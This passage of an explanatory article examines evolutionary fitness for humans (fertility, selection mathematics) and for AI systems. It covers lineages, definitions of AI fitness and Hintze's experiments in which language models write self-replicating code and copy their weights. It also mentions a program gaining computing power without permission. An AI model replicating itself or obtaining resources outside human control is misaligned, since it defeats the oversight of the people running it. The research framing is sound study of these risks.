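# Evolutionary fitness of humans and AI systems, and what it would mean for one to out-compete the other

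## Natural selection and the fitness of humans

In evolutionary biology, fitness is the contribution a type of organism is expected to make to later generations. Biologists measure it as a rate of increase, always in a particular environment. Some researchers argue that AI systems will become fitter than humans and displace them, as one species displaces another. Whether this argument holds depends on what these biological terms mean when applied to people and computer programs.

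The idea that machines might succeed humans is older than computers. Samuel Butler, an Englishman who farmed sheep in New Zealand and later wrote novels, obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived there, according to the historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people played the role of natural selection. He argued that people were building their own successor in "the supremacy of the earth". He expected humans to live on much as horses and dogs do, kindly treated because the machines would depend on them, but he ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine. In *Artificial Life*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin (1991) forecast that within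 fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve into new forms. The closest existing example they gave was the computer virus, which could copy itself but still needed a programmer in order to evolve. They thought that economic and political pressure would drive such organisms to human levels of complexity, that competition with humans might follow, and that humanity might be the first species to create its own successor.

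Butler wrote about power and self-control, and Farmer and Belin wrote about complexity and intelligence, but neither text gives a way to tell whether humans or machines are winning the competition. Natural selection acts on such qualities only where they change how many descendants something leaves.

### What natural selection requires

In 1970, the American geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard list of requirements for evolution by natural selection, known in biology as Lewontin's conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another, offspring must resemble their parents in the ways the parents differ, and members that differ must leave different numbers of offspring.

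When a dish of bacteria is treated with penicillin, a few cells may carry a mutation that protects them. Most of the other cells die, while the protected ones keep dividing and pass the mutation to their daughter cells, so resistant cells soon make up most of the dish. If all the cells had been alike, the drug could not have made one type more common than another. If the survivors had lived only because they were in a sheltered spot at the edge of the dish, their daughters would have been no more resistant than the rest. Without penicillin, the mutation would not have spread this way, because it would not have helped a cell divide.

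The conditions make no reference to DNA, or even to life, which is why writers on AI have taken them up; Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arranges his argument under the headings of variation, retention and differential fitness. They suffice for selection to take place. They do not settle how fast a population changes, or whether it changes at all once errors in copying have pulled the other way. For that there is an equation, which George Price, an American working in London, published in the same year as Lewontin's list:

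ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

The letter z stands for anything measurable about a member of the population, such as its height, and Z is the average of z across the population. ΔZ is the change in Z from one generation to the next. Each member leaves w offspring, and W is the average of w.

The first term on the right is the part of the change due to selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the number of offspring and the trait. It is positive if members with a high z leave more offspring than members with a low z, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated. Dividing by W expresses the result relative to the average number of offspring, because one extra offspring matters much more when the average is two than when it is two thousand.

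The second term covers imperfect inheritance. Δz is the difference between a member and the average of its offspring. E denotes an average over all members, and the factor w gives more weight to those with many offspring. If offspring match their parents exactly, this term is zero.

Suppose four chain letters are in circulation, two with 100 words and two with 200, so the average length is 150 words. People copy each short letter three times and each long letter once, so W is 2. The covariance is −50, and dividing it by W gives a first term of −25. If the copyists make no changes, the next generation has six short letters and two long ones, with an average of 125 words, 25 fewer than before. If every copyist adds ten words, the second term is +10 and the new average is 135.

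The equation applies to any two populations with a measurable trait and a record of which member of the later population descends from which member of the earlier one. They need not be populations of genes or organisms. Because the equation is an identity, it holds whatever caused the numbers. It can be used to divide a past change into selection and copying error, but forecasting a change requires the values of w beforehand, which a definition of fitness must supply.

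### Fitness, exactly

One candidate definition of fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, called its realised fitness. This is easy to count but explains very little. Suppose lightning kills one identical twin before he has children, and the other goes on to raise four. Their realised fitness is zero and four, although they did not differ in any way a child could inherit. Defining fitness this way also creates a logical problem, because the statement that fitter types leave more offspring becomes true by definition.

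In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed a remedy, the propensity interpretation. They treated fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fitness in this sense is the expected number of offspring in a given environment, calculated by multiplying each possible number by its probability and adding the results. A type that leaves no offspring with probability one half, two with probability one quarter and four with probability one quarter has an expected number of 1.5. One individual's offspring count is poor evidence of this expected number, so biologists usually assign fitness to types and estimate it from many individuals.

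Fitness is defined relative to an environment, so a claim that one type is fitter than another has to specify a place and a time. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene has strong protection against severe malaria, while a person with two copies has a serious blood disease. Carriers of a single copy have had higher fitness than people without the gene where malaria is common, but they have no such advantage where it is absent.

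Absolute fitness measures whether a type grows or shrinks in number, and relative fitness measures whether it grows faster or slower than another type. If two types multiply by 0.9 and 0.8 per generation, both are dying out, but the first makes up a growing share of the survivors. If they multiply by 1.1 and 1.5, the first becomes a negligible fraction of the total over many generations, even though its numbers never fall.

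The expected number of offspring is a sufficient guide to fitness only while conditions stay the same. Suppose every member of type A leaves exactly two offspring in every generation, while members of type B leave three in a good generation and one in a bad one. Good and bad generations are equally likely, and all members of B are affected alike, as they might be by the weather. Both types average two offspring, but populations grow by multiplication. Over one good and one bad generation, type B multiplies by 3 × 1 = 3 and type A by 2 × 2 = 4. B therefore grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation, compared with 2 for A. After twenty generations, a single A has 1,048,576 descendants, while a single B has 59,049 if ten of those generations were good and ten were bad.

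The long-run growth rate captures this. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which a population multiplies per generation. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an ordinary average is the right one to use. Type A has a rate of ln 2, or 0.693, and type B has a rate of (ln 3 + ln 1)/2, or 0.549. Given enough time, the type with the higher rate prevails almost surely. B is ahead of A in about 13 per cent of cases after twenty generations, and in about 0.3 per cent after a hundred. In the rare cases where B wins, it wins by an enormous margin, which keeps its expected number equal to A's throughout. An expected number can therefore be a very misleading guide to what will probably happen.

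B grows more slowly than A in the long run because its members share the same good or bad luck. If each member's luck were independent, about as many members of a large population would have three offspring as one in every generation, and B would nearly double each time, just like A. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use "systematic risk" to mean a risk that strikes many members of a lineage together. In their models, each individual takes one of two actions, offspring inherit the probability of choosing the first, and selection favours the probability with the highest long-run growth.

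That probability can be far from both zero and one. Suppose that the first action yields three offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year, the second action yields the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A type whose members split evenly between the two actions multiplies by 1.5 every year, while a type whose members all take the same action dies out in the first year with the wrong weather for it. The split benefits the lineage without any member having planned it, but no individual gains from it, since each expects 1.5 offspring whichever action it takes.

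### The human figures

Human fitness can be measured for genes, individuals, families or cultures, and the result depends on which one is counted. A gene's fitness depends on the number of its copies, including those carried by relatives. A childless woman whose help allows her sister to raise two extra children has, on average, passed on as many of her genes as she would have by having one child. Cultures can multiply without any births. Farmer and Belin pointed out that culture changes much faster than genes because it transmits acquired characteristics, such as wisdom gained during a lifetime, which genes cannot do.

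These counts can move in opposite directions. The Shakers, an American religious community that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. Members who kept the rule stopped passing on their genes, but the community grew as long as it attracted converts and took in children. It dwindled almost to nothing when recruits stopped coming.

Demographers mostly count people, and their usual measure is the total fertility rate. Pew Research Center defines this as the average number of children that a hypothetical group of women would have over their lifetimes if current fertility rates persisted and none of the women died during their reproductive years. The replacement level, the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration, is about 2.1 where mortality is low. It is above two because more boys than girls are born and some girls do not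 live to have children, and it is higher where more people die young.

Dividing a country's fertility rate by its replacement level gives a rough growth factor per generation. This is about the closest measure of a human population's absolute fitness available from public statistics. At 1.4 births per woman, the factor is about 0.67, so each generation is about a third smaller than the one before.

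The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's population at 8.2 billion and the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. It projected that the population would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which implies average growth of less than 0.4 per cent a year until then.

Fertility varies widely between countries. In *World Fertility 2024* (2025), the United Nations reported that 55 per cent of countries and areas, with more than two thirds of the world's people, had fertility below 2.1 births per woman. More than one in ten were below 1.4, and China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine were below 1.0, a level at which each generation is less than half the size of the last. Another 13 per cent of countries and areas still had four births per woman or more. Most of these are in sub-Saharan Africa, though fertility has fallen there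 too. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), fertility in Africa as a whole fell from almost seven children per woman in the 1970s to almost four today.

Some economists think even these projections are too high. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. The UN did not expect the global fertility rate to fall to 2.1 until 2050. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), the model projects that the world's population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN projects.

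The two forecasts treat low-fertility countries differently. The UN assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women now have fewer than two children on average. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found that the underlying trend was still downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear case of lasting stabilisation. This is a reason to doubt the UN's assumption, but a trend fitted to past data cannot rule out a recovery. The UN also stresses how uncertain the number of future births is.

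A population can keep growing after its fertility falls below replacement. If it grew quickly in the past, it contains many young people, and their children keep the total rising even when each couple has only two. The United Nations attributes around 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the growth it expects up to 2054, to this momentum. Current population growth is therefore a poor measure of current human fitness, since most of it reflects births in earlier decades.

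A population's yearly growth rate also depends on how old parents are when they have children, because that age determines the length of a generation. With a replacement level of 2.1, a population with three births per woman grows by about 1.4 per cent a year if generations last 25 years, and by about 1.0 per cent if they last 35. The United Nations found that by 2024 the mean age of childbearing had passed 30 in two thirds of the countries and areas where fertility was already below 2.1 in 1994. Since those populations are below replacement, longer generations slow their decline.

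### Why richer populations have had fewer children

In most species, more food leads to more offspring. Over the past two centuries, however, people have had fewer children as food has become more plentiful, as part of the demographic transition. According to the United Nations, death rates fall first, especially among infants and children, while birth rates stay high, so the population grows rapidly. Birth rates then also fall, until they roughly match death rates at a low level or drop below them.

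Better living conditions easily explain the fall in deaths, but the fall in births is harder to explain, since richer parents could afford to feed more children. A common economic explanation is that schooling costs money, so parents weigh how many children to have against how much education to give each one. When education pays well, many prefer to spend more on fewer children. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming* describes modelling by Fernández-Villaverde in which falling fertility is closely linked to rising educational attainment. Università Cattolica's summary of the UN's findings adds women's education and employment, which lead many women to have children later or have fewer, and the lack of parental leave and childcare.

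Preference only partly explains low fertility, because people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want. In a survey for the UN Population Fund, described in Global Issues' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025), 21 per cent of respondents cited job insecurity and 19 per cent cited fear of the future. Thirteen per cent of women and eight per cent of men named the unequal division of domestic work as a reason for having fewer children than they wanted.

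Having a small family would be a good reproductive strategy if well-schooled children went on to have enough additional children of their own to make up the difference. An only child would need three times as many children as each child from a family of three to give its parents the same number of grandchildren. Many of the countries that invest most in each child have had low fertility for decades, so well-schooled generations there have not made up the difference.

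The link between wealth and small families, which was never universal, has also weakened. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that fertility is higher in Europe than in Thailand, and higher in Tokyo than in Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago. According to 红星新闻, the researchers think that the very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, and that even theirs will be below replacement. On this view, small families are becoming normal at every level of income, and wealth is becoming a weaker predictor of which populations have fewer children.

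### Fitness is not welfare, and people do not pursue it

Measured by surviving descendants, the fittest national populations today include those of Niger, Chad, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all with at least four births per woman. Few people would call these populations the healthiest or most powerful, or think that life there is easiest. According to the United Nations, 95 per cent of deaths of children under five in 2023 occurred in the 126 countries whose populations are still growing. Life expectancy worldwide reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995, while fertility fell steadily. Better health can raise fitness by letting more people survive to have children, but many populations have become healthier and less fit at the same time.

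The same goes for intelligence and power. People with more schooling, a rough sign of developed ability, have tended to have fewer children. *A lot of people want kids*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that most tyrants in history did not even try to use their position to father thousands of children. Low fitness is not necessarily a misfortune either. A fertility rate does not distinguish a couple who wanted one child and had one from a couple who wanted three but could afford only one, though only the second couple has lost something.

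*A lot of people want kids* also argues that people do not seek fitness. They could have many genetic offspring at little expense by donating to sperm and egg banks, yet the banks have to pay donors, while people compete hard for promotions and university places. Humans evolved to want things that used to lead to offspring, such as sex, status and the company of children, and contraception lets them have some of these without the offspring. The paper then imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness without changing the child's personality. It predicts that if the treatment proved safe and cheap, nearly all parents would eventually accept it, even though their genetic fitness would fall to zero.

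The evidence from donor banks is stronger than the thought experiment, which rests on a guess about how parents would behave. The thought experiment also depends on measuring fitness by counting genes. If we count people or families instead, a child without DNA still counts, and parents who chose the treatment would lose no fitness. Both examples do support the narrower claim that hardly anyone tries to maximise the number of their genes or children. But many people want some children, often more than they have.

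Selection could in time bring wants and births closer together. Lewontin's conditions apply to family size, because people differ in how many children they want, and children somewhat resemble their parents in this, through genes, upbringing or both. Suppose that one per cent of a population has four children per woman and all their descendants do the same, while the rest have 1.6, the Pew Research Center figure for the United States in 2025. The ratio of the minority to the majority then grows by a factor of 2.5 each generation. After five generations the minority makes up half of the population, which has shrunk to about half its original size.

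The calculation shows how strong the effect could be, but it is not a forecast, because real groups lose some of their children to the surrounding culture and large families tend to become smaller as conditions change. The Amish of North America, who have large families and keep most of their children within the community, come close to meeting the assumptions and have been doubling in number roughly every twenty years. The national trends that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick studied show no sign of such an effect so far. A reversal would also be slow, since five human generations take 150 years if parents are about thirty when their children are born.

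## What fitness could mean for an AI system

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI agents, starts as a network of random numbers. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network becomes good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 0.6 billion of these numbers and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) estimates that this training took about 10²³ arithmetic operations.

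The finished numbers are the model's weights. For a model this small, they fit in a file of little more than a gigabyte. To use the model, a company loads the file onto its chips and starts one or more running copies, called instances. Later it may train the model further on new material, which is called fine-tuning, and offer the result as an updated version. Eventually it stops running the old version, but it usually keeps the file, so a retired model, unlike a dead organism, can be run again.

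A single bacterial cell carries its inherited information, takes in food, divides and dies. In an AI system, these functions are spread across a file, the machines that run it and the people who decide what to train next. Anyone assessing the system's fitness therefore has to choose what to count first.

### What counts as an individual

If a company starts a million instances of one model at noon and stops them all at five, has the model reproduced? Something similar happened on a smaller scale in September 2026, when OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the agents reached a solution in about 88 hours.

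If the individual is the weights file, fitness is the number of copies. Copying is easy and exact, and the file's lineage ends when someone deletes the last copy. But a stored file does nothing until someone runs it, so the number of copies doesn't measure how much a model is used. A model that a million people downloaded and never ran would score a million. A company's best model might score far lower because it is kept in a few well-guarded copies, even if it answered questions for half the world.

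The running instance is the more obvious candidate, because it performs the tasks. It is born when someone starts it and dies when someone stops it. By this count, if a company started a million instances of a model at noon and stopped them all by evening, the model would be extinct, even though the company could start another million the next morning. Instances are more like a tree's leaves than its seedlings, since they all come from the same file and do not normally produce one another. They also fail Lewontin's first condition, variation, because their weights are identical, so selection among them cannot change the weights. Any information an instance gathers while working, such as notes on a task, is lost when the instance stops unless someone saves it.

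One could instead count a whole model family, meaning a model and everything that developers have made from it by further training. A family reproduces when someone makes a new variant, which inherits most of its parent's weights, and it dies when nobody runs its members or builds on them. Such families are easy to observe on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces how traits pass from parent to child among two million models there. One of its family trees, which starts from IBM's Granite 3.1, already spanned five generations. But if we count family members, a thousand variants that hobbyists made and never used again count for more than one variant that a bank runs day and night.

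*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes trained models and their lineages as the units of selection, but equates fitness with performance on a range of benchmark tests, so unused variants no longer inflate the fitness figure. However, benchmark scores don't measure how many descendants a model has, and a model can lead every benchmark but leave no successor because it costs too much to run.

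A training recipe (the network design, the data and the training procedure) can also have descendants. Developers copy it by running it again from fresh random numbers, which produces a model with similar abilities but different weights. A recipe dies out when developers stop training with it. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) counts at this level, treating general network designs as lineages. It follows the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, through five generations. Counted this way, almost all of today's competing chatbots belong to a single, very successful type, so the count doesn't show the competition between them.

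Many people now use agents more than bare models. An agent is a model together with instructions, tools, stored notes and the code that connects them. Copying an agent means copying these files, including any notes the original has saved. An agent dies when its owner deletes its files. Some agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own code. An owner can also keep the instructions, tools, notes and code but replace the model with a newer one, perhaps from another company. Whether that counts as a death or an upgrade is a matter of convention, so a count of agent deaths depends on which convention is used.

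Finally, fitness could apply to the company that owns the model. A company grows by adding money, staff and chips, and it dies through bankruptcy. Start-ups founded by its former employees are something like offspring, since they inherit its methods. But a company can prosper while retiring every model it has made. It also consists partly of people, so its growth alone cannot show that AI is gaining on humans.

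### Three definitions of AI fitness

Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as its degree of propagation, which covers copying, imitation and growing use. In one of his examples, the web browser Google Chrome gained users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost users. Microsoft released the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks concludes that Chrome was better at propagating its information, since even its rivals now imitate it.

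This broad definition makes it easy to apply Darwinian reasoning to AI. Hendrycks requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, so nobody has to identify parents or exact copies. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies if its developers reuse a design or a dataset. But the definition provides no unit for measuring propagation. Someone who switches from Chrome to Edge leaves Chrome with one fewer user but still uses its technology, and "degree of propagation" does not settle whether Chrome has become less fit. Two people could apply the definition to the same facts and rank two systems in opposite orders.

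In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A model that needs fifty times as much counts as fifty individuals. A lineage is all the individuals that share an inherited way of behaving, such as those running models from one family or training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they assume lasts between three months and a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Offspring are the individuals carried into the next cycle, and fitness is the lineage's long-run growth rate.

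This definition works well for the million instances. If the company rented the chips for five hours, the lineage kept none of them for the next cycle and had no offspring from them. The afternoon's work still adds to the lineage's fitness if it earned money that later pays for more chips. Measuring fitness in computing power also puts large and small models on one scale, and computing power is scarce because it requires chips and electricity.

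This measure does not capture changes in how much a unit can do. Suppose a lineage has 1,000 units, and its developers find a way to run the same model on a tenth of the computing power. The lineage can now run ten times as many copies on the same units, but its population is still 1,000. A lineage could even shrink by this measure while doing more work every year.

Growth per generation has to be converted to growth per year before two lineages can be compared, because generations differ in length. If a lineage's computing power doubles every year, it multiplies by 2 per generation when a generation lasts a year, but only by about 1.19 when it lasts three months. Hendrycks imagines much shorter generations, in which future systems edit copies of themselves, with several generations passing in minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. The gap between this and Lo and Zhao's 25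 to 120 comes mostly from different definitions of a generation, since a small edit to a program is a much smaller step than training and releasing a new model. Lo and Zhao note that one of their results, an upper limit on how much helpful behaviour selection can sustain, depends on how long a generation is.

They also assume that the instances of a lineage act independently, which is doubtful when all of them run the same weights and may receive similar instructions. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, in which all instances act alike, and find that mixing two behaviours no longer has the advantage it had in the example of wet and dry years.

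A third definition, from *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), applies to AI programs that design their own successors. It defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. In this model, people cannot control which successors a program proposes, but they can decide which ones to run. The model is reasonable as long as people control the computers, but it does not cover a program that obtains computing power without their permission.

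Harris shows that a program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its line will grow. Suppose people quadruple the computing power of program A's line in the first generation, but its descendants are disappointing and the line stays the same size from then on. Program B's line doubles in every generation. After ten generations, A's line has 4 times its original computing power and B's has 1,024 times. Harris calls the relevant long-run average the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, across generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants. Here it is 1 for A and 2 for B.

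### Experiments with models that reproduce

These definitions assume that AI systems can have offspring that vary and resemble their parents. Arend Hintze, who works on artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested this with real models, most of them tiny. Hintze distinguishes five ways in which a language model could reproduce:

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy | Outcome |
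|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights file | The weights, exactly | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a text "genome" | The text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little and stalls |
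| Teaching a new model | The genome text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Billions of tokens and days of computing | The text passes on almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run | No test yet |

In retraining from a genome, the genome is a text of 1,791 characters, nearly all of it computer code. Running the code builds a new network and trains it to recite that same text. Given a fixed prompt, the trained network writes out the text, and this output is the next generation's genome. Any wrong character in it is a mutation. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the code and prompts the networks. It never edits a genome, and it stops the offspring from reading the parent's weights, so the offspring can inherit only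 through the text.

Hintze followed one line for three generations and had each model write twenty genomes. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other seventeen contained mutations, all of them lethal, because almost any change to working code breaks it. One new model was saved under a garbled file name, and the box could not find it. To see whether a harmless mutation would be inherited, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the code. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment was changed to "evs.", and all twenty of its offspring had the same error.

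That established variation and inheritance. To test for selection, Hintze deliberately built a model that copied itself poorly and let a population of 100 such models compete. Only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines that together set features such as the network's width and learning rate, so a mutation could alter the model slightly without breaking it. Each model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations, first to train itself and then to produce offspring at one trillion each. The original model needed 15.6 trillion for its training, so it could have 24 offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 genomes drawn at random from all the offspring.

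After sixteen generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each disabled two of the 48 lines by deleting a line break. The first made the network slightly wider, and the second raised its learning rate. All 88 working models in the final generation had inherited both. The population had nearly failed in generations one to three, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked.

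An earlier version of the experiment shows why the definition of fitness matters. Hintze chose parents by how little training they used, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18. Speed of copying was a bad measure of fitness here for much the same reason that running a million instances for an afternoon is a bad measure of a model's success.

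Selection could also improve abilities other than copying. One line of models carried a table of 64 letters that steered a simulated player, whose task was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its score rose from 47.5 to 100 per cent in 107 steps. It improved this quickly because a piece of its code directed changes at the table and left the copying machinery alone. Text that did not affect reproduction decayed. In another line, which carried 100 general-knowledge facts of this kind, 26 had mutated after 300 steps, and the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

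### Copying without evolution

In practice, people copy AI models by copying their weights, and other researchers have shown that large models can do this themselves when given the means. These copies contain no errors, so they introduce no new variation. Hintze's main conclusion about real models is therefore that a model that makes exact copies of its own weights replicates but does not evolve.

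Hintze tested small networks whose output was a program that copied their weights and deliberately changed a few at random. The same output contained a table for the block-catching task. Average scores among the working models rose only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60, even over as many as 5,000 generations. At the highest mutation rate, one weight in 10,000, most populations died out because harmful changes to the copying code accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Twelve populations survived at that rate because a mutation in each had disabled the line of code that made the random changes, so every later copy was exact. Models with this mutation took over because none of their offspring were defective. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

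Selection generally lowers mutation rates in living things too, but never to zero, because perfect copying would take too much of a cell's resources. A computer uses fewer resources for perfect copying than for any other kind.

Selection can still act on models that copy exactly if they already differ, as the models of rival companies do. Harris goes through a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that covers this case. When offspring are exact copies, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose two models are equally common, and one doubles in each generation while the other triples. The average is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by 0.1, to 2.6. It keeps rising towards 3 as the faster model takes over, but selection alone cannot raise it above 3. A fitter model has to come from elsewhere, which at present means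 from developers.

A lineage can grow without evolving. An unchanging model whose computing power doubles every year has high fitness in Lo and Zhao's sense, but it cannot adapt if conditions become unfavorable.

### Could a large model do this?

Hintze also tested which existing models could write a self-replicating genome. The prompt described what the box does and asked for suitable code. Each model had up to five attempts and received an error report after each failure. Five of nine leading models succeeded, meaning that their genome produced offspring that reproduced in turn. Two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the eighteen mostly smaller models that Hintze ran on local machines did. The count for the leading models is probably too low as a measure of ability, because one was unavailable on the day and a content filter blocked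 the request to Claude Opus 5.5, which had written all of Hintze's own genomes as a coding assistant.

The networks that these genomes train can do almost nothing except recite a text. A large model's knowledge would never fit into such a text, so its offspring would have to learn from the parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The model was too small to write a genome, so Hintze first trained it to recite one. The genome's code then made the model generate a large amount of text and trained a new network, from random weights, to predict each token as the parent would.

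Once the child had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact. Its knowledge lagged far behind, and after two billion tokens its lead over random guessing on seven standard tests was about a third of its parent's. The curve Hintze fitted to the data levels off at 41 per cent of the parent's lead, but a straight line, which would imply no ceiling, fits equally well. The experiment measured only one generation. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as happens when models train repeatedly on the output of other models.

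Training the child model took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a good gaming card. Training it on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days. Training 100 children on that many tokens would take one gaming card about four and a half years, even though this is one of the smallest language models in use. A laboratory with thousands of chips could do it far sooner, so the computing time is a bigger obstacle for an amateur than for a large company. But a company that wants another copy of a model has no reason to train one, because it can copy the file.

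### Inheritance without a biological parallel

Genes cannot pass on what a parent has learned, but when developers teach a model a new skill by fine-tuning, the skill is stored in the weights, so every copy of them has it in full. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed animals evolved this way. Hintze thinks a large model would most plausibly adapt by copying its weights and fine-tuning the copy, and suggests calling this Lamarckian self-modification.

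AI systems can also inherit changes that someone designed. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can reverse them. Harris argues that an advanced AI program could design a successor that has little in common with it. He therefore represents descent as a branching tree of programs in which no line returns to an earlier design. The number of different programs that could fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

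Design does not guarantee improvement. In Harris's model, a program can design a successor less fit than itself, which designs a worse one, and so on, with fitness falling towards zero. He proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has a limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The second condition lets a lineage keep a good design once it has found one. Exact copying alone would stop a lineage from evolving, but it is useful to a lineage that also has another source of new designs.

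How much faster acquired and designed changes make adaptation is the subject of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Lo and Zhao imagine a population in which, as in the example of wet and dry years, only one of two actions yields offspring in each generation. The first action used to succeed 40 per cent of the time, and the population grew fastest when 40 per cent of its members chose it. Then conditions change, and the best share becomes 60 per cent. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. The others have to catch up or give way, and there are three versions of how this happens:

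- In the Darwinian version, nobody's inherited behaviour changes, and the rare, better-adapted type has to outgrow the rest.
- In the Lamarckian version, members of the majority also learn. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best one, and passes the improvement on.
- In the agent-directed version, each generation first tries one or more variants of its behaviour, keeps the best and then learns as before. A single variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it.

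Lo and Zhao measured how many generations it took for the growth lost through poor adaptation to fall to 1% of its initial level. The average was about 145 in the Darwinian version, 22 in the Lamarckian version and 6.2 in the agent-directed version with one variant per generation. With ten variants per generation, the agent-directed average fell to 3.9.

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from the better type being rare at the start. Its long-run growth advantage is 0.081 per generation, so it takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Learning does not require anyone to have the new behaviour at the start, but without such a minority the Darwinian population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

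Lo and Zhao prove this ranking only for cases where learning is fast enough, which in this example means closing more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. If learning closes only one per cent, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations and is slower than the Darwinian one, because the majority learns just enough to weaken the advantage of the better-adapted type without adapting quickly itself.

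The model also assumes that learning and search lead towards the best behaviour. If the test used to judge improvements favours a 50 per cent share when the best is 60, the learners settle at 50, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the population if some members behave in the best way, because they leave more offspring. This takes longer the closer the wrong target is to the right one.

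Separate AI lineages can also combine when developers merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of several that share an ancestor. Sexual reproduction also combines lineages, but a merged model can have five parents instead of two. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives every fine-tuned model exactly one parent, so merged models don't fit in its trees. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) includes merged models among the variants derived from a parent. If a merged model counts as a full offspring of each of its five parents, one new model adds five to the total. Biologists avoid such double counting by crediting each parent with half a child's genes, and crediting each parent model with a fifth of the merged model would do the same.

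Traits can even pass between lineages that share no weights. In distillation, developers train one model on another's output. A company might distil a rival's chatbot and sell a cheaper imitation. If descent means inheriting weights, the original has gained no offspring. By Hendrycks's definition, it has propagated and become fitter. Measured in Lo and Zhao's units, it may be shrinking, because customers who switch to the imitation no longer pay for the original's chips.

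## Comparing the two, and what out-competing would mean

Peppered moths come in a dark and a pale form, which live in the same woods, interbreed and are eaten by the same birds. A biologist can call whichever form is becoming more common the fitter one without deciding anything else, because both forms belong to one population and moths of either colour are counted the same way.

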